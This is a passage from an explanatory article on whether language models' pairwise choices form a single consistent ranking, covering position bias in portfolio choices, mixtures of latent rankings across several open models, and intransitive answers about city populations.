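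The order of the options matters most when the choice is close. Buchanan and Foster studied the seven models whose internal scores can be inspected (all but the Claude, GPT and Gemini models). They counted how often a model chose the same position after two portfolios were swapped, and so switched portfolios. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two were about equally good by the model's own standards. Letting four of the models reason first didn't reliably reduce the bias.

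The high transitivity scores come from averaging over both orders of the options, which cancels the effect of position. So they describe a model's average tendency well, but a user who asks only once may get an answer that doesn't fit the ranking.

### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young challenged the assumption that a language model chooses from a single ranking, with some noise. They tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared every pair within each of four 50-item lists many times, with four wordings, both orders of presentation and random labels. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer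 half-life.

Their test uses a stronger condition than the one about majorities. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The adviser with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% violates this even though his majority choices don't form a cycle. The test therefore checks whether a single scale, with the same kind of noise for every pair, could have produced the data, rather than how often choices form cycles. In nearly all cases no such scale could have, and the excess violations remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

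Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings, in which each answer either follows one ranking drawn at random or, with some probability, is a pure guess. They held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the answers at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and there was little or no gain for jokes and city populations.

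Several rankings can't explain all the violations, though. The fitted model needed only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, yet the earlier test had found violations there too. Noise that differs from pair to pair could explain some of these, as it did for the person who slipped more often on A and C. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across comparisons.

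Their result is compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found. If one ranking dominates, the majority choices will mostly follow it, even though many individual answers come from another ranking.

### Cycles about facts

Studies like these can settle whether one ranking describes a chooser well, but not whether one ranking ought to. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow different utility functions, one nearly indifferent to risk and the other more cautious. Both versions scored above 0.95 on transitivity, so the score gives an investor no reason to prefer either attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster appeal to the money pump to explain why transitivity matters.

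Whether a cycle involves a contradiction depends on what the questions are about. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the size of US cities fitted a mixture of rankings. The most common ranking put Denver, the 19th largest city, 41st, while two others put it third. If the model answers that Denver is larger than a second city, the second larger than a third, and the third larger than Denver, at least one answer is false, whether or not rational preferences must be transitive.

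A cycle of choices among portfolios doesn't by itself show how the chooser reasoned or whether the chooser made a mistake. A model that followed the price rule without error would do badly on a test of transitivity, while one that always chose the portfolio whose description came first alphabetically would get a perfect score.
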